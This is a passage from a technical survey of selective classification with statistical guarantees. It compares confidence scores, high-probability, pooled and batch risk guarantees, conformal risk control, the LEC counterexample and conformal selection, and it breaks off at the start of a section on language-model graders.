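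Pugnana and colleagues ran the broadest benchmark, testing 18 methods on 44 data sets of images and tables. An ensemble of ten networks, ranked by average softmax response, came first at every coverage. But the top 8 to 14 methods, depending on the setting, were statistically indistinguishable, and softmax response on a single network was usually a close second. On problems with more than two classes, the two methods of Franc and colleagues, which train a second model to predict where the first will err, did worst. Franc and colleagues had reported that one of the two consistently beat common baselines.

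This may be partly because both methods in the benchmark set aside half of the training data for the second model, which weakens the classifier. Kuboyama removed this difference by fixing the classifier and comparing its class probability with the output of a model trained to predict its loss. The class probability did better in 35 of 54 comparisons and the loss predictor in 17, with two ties.

Pugnana and colleagues also ran SGR on 16 of the methods, with δ = 0.001, and found that coverage depended heavily on the score. For the strictest target, a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common class, average coverage was 48% for the ensemble and about 16% for one of the loss predictors. A method called SCROSS reached 56%, but the proof does not cover it, because the proof assumes a fixed f and κ and SCROSS takes its scores from several networks trained on overlapping parts of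 the data.

At that target, the loss predictor's test error averaged three times r*, and the benchmark paper concludes that SGR often fails when the target is strict. The theorem allows this because its guarantee applies to b*, not r*. Comparing b* with r* would probably have turned most of these violations into refusals to certify.

The newest comparison, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), compares softmax response with 18 existing scores and a new one, CANARY, all computed from already trained networks. It uses five ImageNet classifiers and 77 sets of altered or unusual images. CANARY removes the main directions of variation from the features in the network's last internal layer, measures how far the remainder lies from training examples of the predicted class, and combines this distance with softmax response. The table gives the average excess AURC, times 1,000, for three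 of the classifiers.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 58.2 | 61.4 | 87.5 |
| Best existing rival | 58.9 | 59.3 | 83.1 |
| Max logit | 84.7 | 89.7 | 123.0 |
| CANARY | 57.8 | 56.9 | 78.0 |

On each of these three classifiers, at most one of the 18 existing rivals beat softmax response. CANARY matched or beat it in 382 of the 385 combinations of classifier and image set, but the gain ranged from under 1% to 11% and was largest where softmax response ranked worst. The comparison omits logit margins and Cattelan and Silva's normalised logits, so it doesn't show whether these less computationally demanding fixes would do as well. The images also deliberately differ from the training data, whereas a guarantee needs calibration and deployment inputs from the same population.

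A better score has the same effect for generated text, though scores for generated text are a separate subject. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, changed the score and raised the share of withheld answers that were wrong from 59% to 85% at the same coverage.

### Choosing a score costs labels

Because of these differences, a user may be tempted to try several scores on the calibration set and keep the one that certifies the most coverage. That breaks the guarantee unless the user accounts for having tried several. As an extreme case, suppose κ is flexible enough to memorise the calibration set, giving 1 to every input that f got right, 0 to every input it got wrong, and 1 to any input it has never seen. For the classifier with a 20% error rate and 1,000 calibration examples, the selective classifier accepts 800 answers,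 all correct, and the Clopper–Pearson bound on its error rate at δ = 5% is 0.37%. On new inputs it accepts everything and is wrong 20% of the time.

Choosing among three standard scores does much less damage, but the winner's curse still applies.

One remedy is to develop κ on data separate from the calibration set. Kotte proves that any combination of scores fitted this way keeps the guarantee. CANARY's weight and Cattelan and Silva's normalisation also need labels from outside the calibration set.

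The other remedy, which *ShiftGuard* used, is to count the choice of score as part of the search. With three scores, each gets its own fixed sequence of thresholds at level δ/3. For r* = δ = 5%, the guarantee then requires at least 80 accepted examples with no errors, up from 59.

Finding the best score reliably can take far more labels than that. Kuboyama calculated how many of 10,000 images someone must label to be certain which of three scores (softmax response, negative entropy or softmax margin) has the lowest AUGRC on those images. Across ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, this took 68% to 91% of the labels. Finding a score within 0.0005 of the best took 50% to 67%. Most users don't need certainty about a fixed set, and the AUGRCs were so close that choosing the wrong score would have made little difference.

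Kotte similarly found that, with language models, fitting a combination of scores on separate data improved the ranking slightly but certified no additional cases. A user with few labels usually does better to choose softmax response in advance and use every label to set the threshold. The exception is a network like EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose risk-coverage curve flattens out above the target error rate. Using a few hundred labels on a new score can then give some coverage where softmax response gives none.

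## Can the user choose the coverage and still have a guarantee?

A user can fix the coverage first and then get a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate at that coverage, but can't choose both numbers. Starting from coverage often makes sense. For example, a company whose staff can check 200 of every 1,000 documents needs a system that answers the other 800, and wants to know how many of those answers will be wrong.

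### Two problems, one curve

SGR and its successors address the fixed-risk problem:

maximise coverage(θ) subject to R(θ) ≤ r*.

The company has the fixed-coverage problem, with a target coverage c₀:

minimise R(θ) subject to coverage(θ) ≥ c₀.

Franc and colleagues call these the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models. Both have the same kind of optimal rule, so they usually lead to the same points on the risk-coverage curve. In the earlier three-group population, 50% of inputs have a 1% chance of error, 30% have a 6% chance and 20% have a 30% chance. A target risk of 5% then gives a coverage of 86.8%, and setting that coverage as the target gives a risk of 5%.

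The correspondence fails where the curve is flat or the limit has no effect. At 30% coverage the lowest possible risk is 1%, but a user who sets a risk limit of 1% gets 50% coverage, because the whole first group meets that limit. A user who sets a limit of 10% gets full coverage at a risk of 8.3%, the classifier's overall error rate.

With real confidence scores, lowering coverage doesn't always lower the error rate. In the ten-example table at the start, a threshold of 0.91 gives exactly 40% coverage with a 25% error rate, while 0.74 gives 70% coverage with a 14% error rate. A user who needs at least 40% coverage is therefore better off with 0.74. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that aiming for the lowest permitted coverage isn't always optimal, but find that it works well in practice.

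### Certifying the error at 80% coverage

Coverage doesn't depend on labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to set the threshold. Pugnana and colleagues use the standard method, which puts θ at a percentile of held-out scores (the 20th for 80% coverage). If those scores come from a separate sample, the labelled examples are free for a single test:

1. Compute κ for u unlabelled inputs from the population the classifier will serve. Set θ to the a-th highest score, where a = c₀ · u.
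2. Run the classifier on the m labelled examples. Count the accepted ones, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for e errors in n answers, at the full δ.

The labelled examples had no influence on θ, so the test needs no correction for searching.

Suppose c₀ = 80%, u = 10,000, m = 1,000 and δ = 5%. The threshold is the 8,000th highest of the unlabelled scores. It will accept about 800 of the labelled examples, give or take 25. Say it accepts 800, and the classifier gets 24 of them wrong, a measured error rate of 3.0%. The upper limit on the selective risk is then 4.2%. At the 0.5% level that SGR uses for each of its ten tests, the limit for the same counts would be 4.9%.

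This procedure always returns a limit on the error rate, but it may be higher than the user hoped. If the user then lowers the coverage and tries again, δ has to account for every coverage tried. The user can instead name several coverages beforehand and divide δ among them. With three coverages, such as 70%, 80% and 90%, the limit at 80% rises from 4.2% to 4.6%, and the user can pick any of the three after seeing all the limits.

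### How far the true coverage can fall short

The threshold accepts exactly 80% of the unlabelled sample, but its coverage in the population will differ slightly. The size of the difference follows a known law. Replace each score by the share of the population that scores at least as high. If the scores have no ties, these shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. The coverage at the a-th highest score is the a-th smallest of u such uniform numbers, so

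coverage(θ) ~ Beta(a, u + 1 − a).

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) proves the equivalent statement for the share of scores below a threshold. Here the true coverage follows a Beta(8,000, 2,001) distribution, so it lies between 79.2% and 80.8% for 95% of unlabelled samples.

The 5% quantile of the same distribution, here 79.3%, is a 95% lower confidence bound on coverage. It equals the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for 8,000 acceptances in 10,000 trials, and it is exact because the user fixed the rank in advance. To be 95% sure of at least 80% coverage, the user can set θ at about the 8,070th highest score instead.

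Fisch and colleagues give a simpler bound: the probability that coverage falls short of c₀ by ε or more is at most exp(−2uε²). For u = 10,000 inputs at the 5% level, this bound allows a shortfall of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the exact calculation.

Ties do not weaken the coverage guarantee if the classifier accepts every score equal to θ. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the Beta distribution then becomes a lower bound. Pugnana and colleagues' rule accepts only scores strictly above the threshold, so many scores tied at the threshold could push coverage well below the target.

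If there are no spare unlabelled inputs, the user can set the threshold from the labelled examples' scores. Balaji's proof for ranks fixed in advance covers this case, provided the example at the threshold is excluded from both the count and the accepted set. The coverage is then less certain. With rank 800 of 1,000, the 95% lower bound on coverage is 77.8%.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, pursue the same goal with a more complicated algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Coverage. It uses SGR's binary search but bounds coverage from below, again at level δ/k per step. The proof has the same gap as SGR's, and the printed formula counts one acceptance too many, which makes the bound slightly too high. Neither fault matters much in large samples. The search is also unnecessary, because the Beta distribution gives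 the right rank before anyone looks at the scores.

The error limit and the coverage bound can each fail, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. To claim both with 95% confidence, the user has to split the 5% between them. Unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful, so it makes sense to give coverage the smaller share. With 1% for coverage and 4% for the error limit, the user in the example can claim both that the classifier answers at least 79.1% of inputs and that it gets at most 4.3% of those answers wrong.

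### Answering almost nothing, and asking for too much

A risk guarantee without a coverage bound is easy to satisfy, because the classifier can abstain on almost every input. At r* = δ = 5%, 59 answers with no errors are enough. That is 5.9% of a calibration set of 1,000 but only 0.06% of a set of 100,000, so a larger calibration set lets a classifier with lower coverage get the same guarantee. A coverage guarantee alone is just as easy to satisfy, because the classifier can answer everything.

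It may be impossible to guarantee a chosen error rate at a chosen coverage. The table gives the selective risk for the three-group population at several coverages under a random score, the best real score (which can use only the input) and the perfect score.

| Coverage | Random score | Best real score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 80% | 8.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0% |
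| 95% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The third column shows the frontier for this classifier. No score and no amount of calibration data will give it 80% coverage at a 2% risk. You can't see this limit from the minimum-abstention formula, which describes the perfect score and allows coverage of up to 93.6% at that risk.

For problems with two classes, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* bounds the gap between a real classifier and the perfect score at a given coverage by the sum of three terms: label noise among the accepted inputs, the classifier's shortcomings, and the accuracy lost through bad ranking. The calibration set affects none of them. A better κ reduces only the ranking term, which is already zero for the best real score in the table. To get higher accuracy than that score gives at the same coverage, the user needs a better classifier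 or more informative inputs.

A target just inside the frontier is possible but requires many examples. At 80% coverage, the best real score has a risk of 2.875%. The user would need about 114,000 accepted examples for an 80% chance of certifying a 3% target at δ = 5%.

Calibration data can help distinguish the two situations. In the worked example, with 24 errors in 800 answers, the 95% lower limit on the selective risk is 2.1%, so a user who hoped for 2% at that threshold can conclude that more labels won't help. More labels might help if the target were 4%, which lies between the two limits.

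### A joint certificate for risk and coverage

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) gives a procedure that certifies both selective risk and coverage while searching for a threshold. The user sets a target risk r*, a minimum coverage c_min and a failure probability δ. The procedure searches a grid of N pairs (λ, θ), where θ is the confidence threshold and λ adjusts the answer, for instance by enlarging or shrinking a set of candidate labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, it either reports that no pair qualifies or returns one with selective risk at most r* and coverage at least c_min. It also gives a lower bound on utility, defined as the value of the answers minus a penalty for each refusal.

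The data must be independent draws, split into three separate parts. The first trains f and κ, the second fixes the grid and the user's settings, and the third, with m examples, is used only for certification. Losses may be graded and need not fall steadily as λ or θ changes.

For each pair, the procedure gives every certification example the value

Z = A · (L − r*),

where L is the loss and A is 1 if the classifier accepts the example and 0 if it declines. This is the score of Angelopoulos and colleagues with r* subtracted, so the risk target is met when the average of Z in the population is at most zero. The search then goes as follows:

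1. Compute an empirical Bernstein upper limit on the average of Z.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on coverage.
3. Keep the pair if the first limit is at most zero and the second is at least c_min.
4. Among the pairs kept, return the one with the highest lower bound on utility.

The failure probability is divided as follows, with each event's share split equally over the N pairs:

| What must hold for the grid | Share of δ |
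|---|---|
| Risk limits | 1/16 |
| Coverage limits | 1/16 |
| Number accepted is not far below its expected value | 1/16 |
| Number accepted is not far above its expected value | 1/16 |
| Utility limits | 1/2 |
| Unused | 1/4 |

The proof that the returned pair meets r* and c_min uses only the first two rows. The two rows about the number accepted are used for a different claim, that the procedure will find any pair that meets the targets by a large enough margin. That claim also needs at least 32 · ln(32N/δ)/c_min certification examples, or about 32,000 in the main ImageNet experiment. A user who cares only about risk and coverage doesn't need these extra requirements.

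In that experiment, three ResNet classifiers output sets of labels, with r* = 5%, c_min = 1%, δ = 5%, 35 pairs and 33,000 images. The median certified coverage over 20 random splits was 27.5% for ResNet-50, 80.5% for ResNet-101 and 82.9% for ResNet-152. A Hoeffding-based method certified nothing, but it was a weak baseline because it divides its margin by c_min, which gives a margin of 105 percentage points on an error rate. When Yu and Liu replaced c_min with a lower bound on the actual coverage, the Hoeffding method matched the maximum coverage of their own method on all three networks, but it still certified fewer pairs, with 7 against 21 on ResNet-50.

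The gain was clearer on COCO, a set of 5,000 photographs. The model labels every pixel, and the loss is the share of pixels it gets wrong. With both targets and δ at 10%, the joint method certified a pair in 29 of 30 splits, with a median coverage of 22.1%, while the Hoeffding bounds certified none. None of the 29 certified pairs exceeded the target risk on the test images. On ADE20K, a similar task with only 1,500 certification images and a right-or-wrong loss, Hoeffding's bound gave 4.3 and 10.7 percentage points more coverage for the two models tested.

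The empirical Bernstein bound works well on COCO, where many examples are accepted and the losses vary little. For right-or-wrong answers, the joint method needs more labelled examples than necessary. In the worked example, with 24 errors in 800 answers, a 5% target and only one candidate threshold, the joint method's risk test fails. At the same error rate and coverage, it would need about 3,000 labelled examples to pass, whereas Clopper–Pearson passes with 1,000.

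Yu and Liu also report that a Bernstein bound on the accepted examples alone is tighter than theirs, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 on the three ImageNet networks. They object that it does not guarantee coverage, but a user can add a Clopper–Pearson limit on coverage and compute each limit at δ/(2N), which certifies risk and coverage together for every pair on the grid. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, Clopper–Pearson can supply both limits.

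### Selective prediction sets and their "coverage rate"

An earlier line of work uses "coverage" to mean something else. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* trains models that either decline or output a set of outcomes, such as a range for how long a patient will stay in intensive care. Its coverage rate is the share of accepted sets that contain the true outcome. If a set that misses the outcome counts as an error, this rate is one minus the selective risk. It does not measure how many patients get an answer.

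The share of inputs answered depends on a penalty for declining to answer, as in Chow's formulation, and on another penalty that discourages answers on unfamiliar inputs. After training, the method estimates the coverage rate on held-out data and computes a confidence interval for it. To use the data more fully, it can split them into folds, train one model with each fold held out, and combine the models into an ensemble.

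These intervals rely on a normal approximation, so they lack the finite-sample guarantee of a binomial limit. The difference is small when there are many errors. For 24 misses in 800 accepted sets, the approximation gives an upper limit of 4.0% on the miss rate, while the exact binomial limit is 4.2%.

The paper suggests that users who can't specify a rejection penalty should fit models over a range of penalties, plot the acceptance rate against the loss, and pick a point. If the plot and the interval use the same held-out data, the interval must be corrected for the choice among models.

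## Does the guarantee hold for this calibration set, or only on average?

The guarantees described so far hold for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. Several newer methods drop δ and control only an average over calibration sets. They can accept more inputs for the same r*, but a user with an unlucky calibration set may deploy a threshold whose risk is well above r*.

### Three promises

Let θ̂ be the threshold that a procedure chooses from the calibration set. SGR and fixed-sequence testing aim for the high-probability guarantee:

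P( R(θ̂) > r* ) ≤ δ.

The pooled guarantee limits the ratio of expected accepted errors to expected acceptances:

P( f(X) ≠ Y and κ(X) ≥ θ̂ ) / P( κ(X) ≥ θ̂ ) ≤ r*.

Here both probabilities are taken over random draws of the calibration set as well as the new input. If thousands of teams each calibrated on their own data and then pooled their accepted answers, this ratio would be the share of those answers that were wrong.

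The batch guarantee concerns a finite set of inputs that the classifier handles together:

E[ wrong accepted answers / max(1, accepted answers) ] ≤ r*.

This average runs over calibration sets and batches. Statisticians call the left side the false discovery rate.

None of these guarantees implies another. The table shows three invented procedures, each with a usual outcome and an unlucky one. Both r* and δ are 5%, and the batches are large enough that the share of errors in a batch matches the selective risk.

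| Procedure | Usual threshold | Unlucky threshold | Calibration sets over r* | Pooled error rate | Average share of errors in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% of sets: coverage 50%, risk 4.9% | 4% of sets: coverage 50%, risk 30% | 4% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| B | 80% of sets: coverage 60%, risk 4% | 20% of sets: coverage 10%, risk 12% | 20% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| C | 90% of sets: coverage 20%, risk 4% | 10% of sets: coverage 90%, risk 9% | 10% | 5.7% | 4.5% |

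Procedure A meets only the high-probability guarantee, which does not limit the error rate of the unlucky thresholds. Procedure B meets only the pooled guarantee. The classifier answers few inputs at the bad thresholds, so they add few errors to the pool. Procedure C meets only the batch guarantee, which weights every calibration set equally, regardless of coverage.

A batch with no accepted answers counts as having no errors. So if a procedure accepts nothing in nine batches out of ten, and half of the answers it accepts in the tenth are wrong, its error rate averages 5% across batches.

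### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods treat the new input as one more member of the calibration set and derive their guarantees from exchangeability. Conformal risk control applies this idea to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as θ rises. One such loss is 1 if the classifier accepts an input and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The method picks the lowest θ for which

(total loss on the m calibration examples + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ r*.

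The added 1 is the largest loss the new input could have. With m = 999 and r* = 5%, the rule allows 49 accepted errors. For a single threshold, a high-probability certificate for the same joint error rate at δ = 5% would allow only 38.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, separates the proof into parts, which amount to four steps:

1. Add the new input, with its true label, to the calibration set. Let θ* be the lowest threshold whose average loss on all m + 1 examples is at most r*. Nobody can compute θ* in practice, because the new label is unknown.
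2. By exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so its expected loss at θ* is at most r*.
3. The chosen threshold θ̂ is never below θ*, because the added 1 already allows for the worst possible new example.
4. Raising the threshold from θ* to θ̂ cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss at θ̂ is also at most r*.

Step 4 works for the joint error rate. It fails for selective risk, which can rise when the threshold rises.

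### Selective risk as a running total

Write "error" for a variable that is 1 if the answer is wrong and "accepted" for one that is 1 if the classifier accepts the input. Both are 0 otherwise. If coverage is above zero, we can rewrite the risk limit without a ratio:

E[error × accepted] / E[accepted] ≤ r*

E[error × accepted] − r* · E[accepted] ≤ 0

E[(error − r*) × accepted] ≤ 0.

Yu and Liu's joint certificate bounds this quantity. If the expectation also runs over calibration sets, with θ̂ as the threshold, the last line is the pooled guarantee.

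A declined input contributes nothing to the total. Accepting a right answer lowers it by r*, and accepting a wrong one raises it by 1 − r*. At r* = 5%, it takes 19 right answers to make up for one error. In the ten-example table at the start, with r* = 20%, the total changes as follows when θ falls from one example to the next:

−0.2, −0.4, −0.6, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 1.0.

The total crosses zero repeatedly, so we cannot infer from θ̂ ≥ θ* which of the two has the lower expected loss.

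### Stability in place of a one-way loss

Angelopoulos replaces step 4 with a condition on how much the threshold depends on any single example. Each of the m + 1 examples has a loss at the threshold fitted without it and a loss at a reference threshold fitted to all of them. The rule is β-stable if the differences between these two losses average at most β. If the reference rule also keeps the expected loss at or below r* − β, the expected loss on a new input is at most r*. When the loss never rises with θ, β is zero and the method reduces to conformal risk control.

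For selective classification, Angelopoulos studies the plain rule of taking the lowest threshold whose measured error rate is at most r*. The loss is the score from Learn then Test, which counts a refusal as r*. If no two confidence scores are equal, the rule is stable with

β = 2 · max(r*, 1 − r*) · E[K] / (m + 1),

where K is the largest number of ranks by which the threshold moves when one example is missing. The bound depends on K because an example's loss changes only if it lies between the old threshold and the new one. Angelopoulos also shows that E[K] is at most the expected number of ranks at which the running error rate falls in a narrow band just above r*. With a good κ, the running error rate passes through this band quickly, so K is small. If it hovers near r* over a long stretch of the ranking, removing one example can move the threshold a long way.

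With m = 1,000, r* = 5% and E[K] = 10, β is 1.9 percentage points. The paper's corollary adds β directly to the permitted selective risk, but the loss is an average over all inputs, including declined ones. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that a slack of β in this loss guarantees only a selective risk of at most r* + β/coverage. At 50% coverage, this adds 3.8 points to r* instead of 1.9.

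Since E[K] is unknown, Angelopoulos estimates β directly with the bootstrap. The method draws many samples from the calibration set with replacement, measures the instability in each and averages the results. It then runs the plain rule with r* lowered by this estimate. The estimate has no general finite-sample proof, and Angelopoulos lists finding one as future work.

The ImageNet test used a ResNet-152 classifier, 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated β was 0.006. Over 100 random resamplings of the data, the plain rule's accuracy was just below 90% and the corrected rule's just above. Learn then Test, with δ = 10%, was clearly more conservative, and its results varied more from sample to sample.

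A rule whose average is on target can exceed the target about half the time, so the plain rule can do this well here even though it exceeded a 5% target in about half or more of Zhou and Wang's simulated trials. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, found this pattern in an object-detection task with 2,500 calibration images and a target loss of 33%. The average loss under conformal risk control was close to the target, but the test loss exceeded it in about 48% of 3,000 random splits, and in 45% with the bootstrap correction. Some of these excesses are noise, since each test set had only 800 images.

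### Linear Expectation Constraints and a counterexample

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, proposed a simple rule for the pooled guarantee, called Linear Expectation Constraints. It takes the lowest threshold at which the running total on the calibration set is at most −1, or equivalently

errors + 1 ≤ r* × accepted.

At r* = 5%, a threshold passes with 20 accepted examples if none are errors, or with 220 if ten are. A single Clopper–Pearson test at δ = 5% requires 59 accepted examples with no errors, or 336 with ten. By the paper's theorem, the pooled error rate stays within r* if the data are exchangeable.

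The theorem is false. The 2026 paper, which has the same first author, gives a counterexample with m = 25, r* = 20% and a population in four bands:

| Band, from most to least confident | Share of inputs | f's answer | Selective risk if θ is at the band's lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | always right | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | always wrong | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | always right | 16.7% |
| 4 | 40% | always wrong | 50% |

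The true risk is at most 20% if coverage is at most 12.5%, or between 50% and 62.5%. Suppose the 25 calibration examples include three from band 1, none from band 2, ten from band 3 and twelve from band 4. The first 13 answers are right, which brings the total to −2.6. The next two are wrong and raise it to exactly −1, so the rule accepts them too. On average, a threshold at this rank has a coverage of about 66%, and a threshold with that coverage has a selective risk of about 24%. About 7% of calibration sets have no examples from band 2.

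Wang and colleagues added up the results for all 3,276 ways of dividing 25 examples among the four bands. On average, the rule accepts 26.0% of inputs and gives a wrong answer on 5.4% of all inputs, so the pooled error rate among accepted inputs is 20.8%. The rule declines every input in 54% of calibration sets.

The original proof replaces the expected loss of the new input with an average that includes the calibration examples. But because of the winner's curse, the calibration examples tend to have lower losses at the chosen threshold than a new input. The −1 was meant to compensate for this, but it isn't always enough. It also leaves no margin when the rule declines everything, because the total is then zero.

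The excess in this example is small, and the authors found it after examining 33 combinations of distribution and sample size. For another banded population, they calculated that the rule stays within the target. In their question-answering tests, the measured pooled error rate exceeded the target in 21 of 60 settings, but the lower end of a 95% interval was above the target in only four. The rule may work well in practice, but it doesn't have the guarantee stated in its theorem.

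### A repair with a safe starting point

The 2026 paper's repair, SC-LEC, starts from a threshold that is known to be safe, called the anchor, and lets the search go only a limited distance below it. The anchor must have a margin η:

coverage × (r* − selective risk) ≥ η.

If r* = 5%, an anchor with 60% coverage and 2% selective risk has a margin of 1.8%. An anchor that accepts very few inputs has a small margin even if it makes no errors.

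On a fresh calibration set, the search may then accept up to h examples ranked just below the anchor. It takes the lowest threshold in this window at which the running total is at most zero. By exchangeability, a new input has at most an h/(m + 1) chance of falling within the window, and accepting it there adds at most 1 − r* to the total. The pooled guarantee therefore holds if the anchor's margin covers this cost:

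(1 − r*) · h / (m + 1) ≤ η · (1 − q),

where q is an upper limit on the probability that the anchor itself fails the test on the calibration set. In one of the paper's examples, with r* = 20%, m = 2,738 and η = 8.06%, the search may add up to 275 examples. For the anchor above with the 1.8% margin, m = 1,000 would allow only 18. The paper also gives a stricter version of this condition, based on stability.

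The proof requires independent draws and confidence scores without ties, although random tie-breaking takes care of the latter. The user also needs a valid margin. The true margin is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit for it on a separate labelled set, and this limit can fail with probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to certify the anchor, the error rate pooled over later calibration sets is at most r*. Even with the additional labels, this guarantee does not bound the error rate of the particular threshold that the user deploys.

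Learn then Test, whose guarantee does apply to that threshold, accepted more inputs than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons and fewer in six. In one of the 51, the model's overall error rate was 16% and the target was 20%, so the model could have answered every question and still met the target. SC-LEC accepted 77.5% of the questions and Learn then Test accepted 99.9%, using the same 6,572 labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show no practical advantage for SC-LEC over Learn then Test.

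### A finite list of thresholds

Aldirawi and colleagues take a different approach and calculate how far the average can exceed the target. They apply the conformal risk control rule to a list of N thresholds fixed in advance, for losses between 0 and 1 that may rise and fall. If the examples are independent draws and the strictest threshold has an expected loss of at most r*, then the expected loss on a new input is at most r* + D, where

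D = √( ln(2N) / 2m ) + 1 / ( 2 · √( 2m · ln(2N) ) ).

For 100 thresholds, D is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration examples, 1.8 points with 10,000 and 0.56 points with 100,000. Doubling the number of thresholds to 200 barely changes these figures.

To show why the length of the list matters, Aldirawi and colleagues analyse an example in which every threshold except the strictest has the same expected loss, which is above the target, and the losses at different thresholds are independent. Suppose the target is 5%, the expected loss at each unsafe threshold is 10%, and each unsafe threshold has a 1% chance of passing. With 20 unsafe thresholds, the rule's expected loss is 1.8%, because it usually falls back on the strictest threshold, where the loss is zero. With 100, its expected loss is 6.3%, which exceeds the target. In a real selective classifier, neighbouring thresholds share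 most of their examples, so the effect is weaker. But they also prove that for some distributions the excess is of order √(ln N / m), so a better proof could not remove it for this rule.

To guarantee r* itself, the user can run the rule with r* − D as the target. This requires the strictest threshold on the list to have an expected loss of at most r* − D. In selective classification, declining every input gives a loss of exactly r*, which is too high. The strictest threshold must therefore have a margin of at least D, where margin is defined as for SC-LEC's anchor. A margin can't exceed r*. With 1,000 examples and 100 thresholds, D is above 5%, so the user can never guarantee a 5% target this way. With 10,000 examples, a strictest threshold with 60% coverage and 2% risk would just suffice.

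### Selecting from one batch

Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès introduced conformal selection in 2023 for choosing items from a batch, such as drug candidates for laboratory tests. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, explain how it controls the false discovery rate. For a classifier and a batch of b inputs, the procedure is:

1. For each input in the batch, count the calibration examples that f got wrong and that have at least as high a confidence score. Add 1 and divide by m + 1. The result is the input's conformal p-value.
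2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most r* · k/b.
3. Accept the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

The p-value satisfies P(f is wrong on the input and p ≤ t) ≤ t for every t. A low p-value means that calibration errors with confidence this high are rare. Steps 2 and 3 are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control false discoveries when testing many hypotheses.

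In effect, the procedure estimates the joint error rate from the calibration set, divides it by the coverage in the batch and compares the result with r*. With m = 999, b = 200 and r* = 5%, it can accept 100 inputs if at most 24 calibration errors rank at or above the least confident of those inputs. If about 500 calibration examples rank that high, their measured error rate is 4.8%. A high-probability test of a single threshold at δ = 5% would allow at most 16 errors in 500, or 3.2%.

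The calibration examples and the batch must be exchangeable, but they don't have to be independent. The cut-off depends on the whole batch, so the user can't decide on any input until every input in the batch has a confidence score.

### E-values for graded losses

A p-value works for answers that are either right or wrong. For graded losses, such as the money wasted on a failed drug candidate, Bai and Jin use e-values. Their version is a non-negative number e, computed without knowing the input's loss L, that satisfies

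E[L · e] ≤ 1.

A large e is evidence that the new input's loss, L, is small. The method chooses a threshold in a way that treats all m + 1 examples alike. If the classifier accepts the new input, e is m + 1 divided by the total loss of the accepted examples, including the new one. If it declines, e is zero. Multiplying e by L gives m + 1 times the new input's share of the total loss. The examples' shares add up to at most 1 and have equal expected values, so the expected value of eL is at most 1. Since L is unknown, the method computes e for every possible loss from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest result.

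A short argument turns e-values into guarantees. Suppose the classifier accepts an input only if e ≥ 1/r*. Then r* · e is at least 1 for every accepted input, so

E[L × accepted] ≤ r* · E[L · e] ≤ r*.

This limits the expected loss per input, counting declined inputs as zero, and leads to the same decisions as conformal risk control.

To limit the average loss among the accepted inputs, the user sorts the batch by e from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at least b/(r* · k), and accepts the first k inputs. Each accepted input then adds L/k to the average loss, and L/k is at most r* · L · e/b. Summing over the batch and taking expectations shows that the expected average loss is at most r*.

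For example, suppose m = 999 and the accepted calibration examples have a total loss of 9. If we allow a loss of 1 for the new input, e is 1,000/10 = 100. In a batch of 200 with r* = 5%, the k-th e-value must be at least 4,000/k, so the procedure needs at least 40 inputs with e-values this high. With fewer, the same expected loss would be spread over too few acceptances.

For right-or-wrong answers, computing e with L fixed at 1 gives the same selections as conformal selection. Bai and Jin recommend the per-input limit for users with a fixed budget for total losses, and the batch limit for those who want to use only low-risk predictions.

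### Matching the promise to the use

The high-probability guarantee is the right choice for a single long deployment. A hospital that sets a threshold once and uses it for a year doesn't benefit from the better thresholds that other calibration sets would have produced.

The pooled guarantee suits an organisation that recalibrates many times on fresh data and cares about its total errors, such as a company that sets a separate threshold for each of several hundred clients. It does not protect an individual client. The safest way to get it may be through a high-probability certificate with a small δ. If each threshold meets a target r′ with probability at least 1 − δ, the pooled error rate is at most

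r′ + (1 − r′) · δ / (average coverage).

With δ = 0.1% and an average coverage of at least 50%, certifying each threshold at 4.8% keeps the pooled error rate below 5%.

For a single batch, such as a fixed library of compounds, conformal selection or the e-value method fits best. If the user reuses the same calibration set for later batches, the guarantee still holds for each batch on average over possible calibration sets, but an unlucky set can raise the error rate in every batch.

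## Does the method work for language models and other current systems?

SGR and its successors require only a record of whether each accepted answer was wrong, so their mathematics applies unchanged to generated text. Errors are harder to identify in text than in class labels, which a program can compare directly with the true class. For example, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, not Sydney" are the same answer to a question about Australia's capital, despite the different wording. Answers can be graded by a person, a formula that measures similarity to a reference answer, or another language model.

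### When the grader makes mistakes

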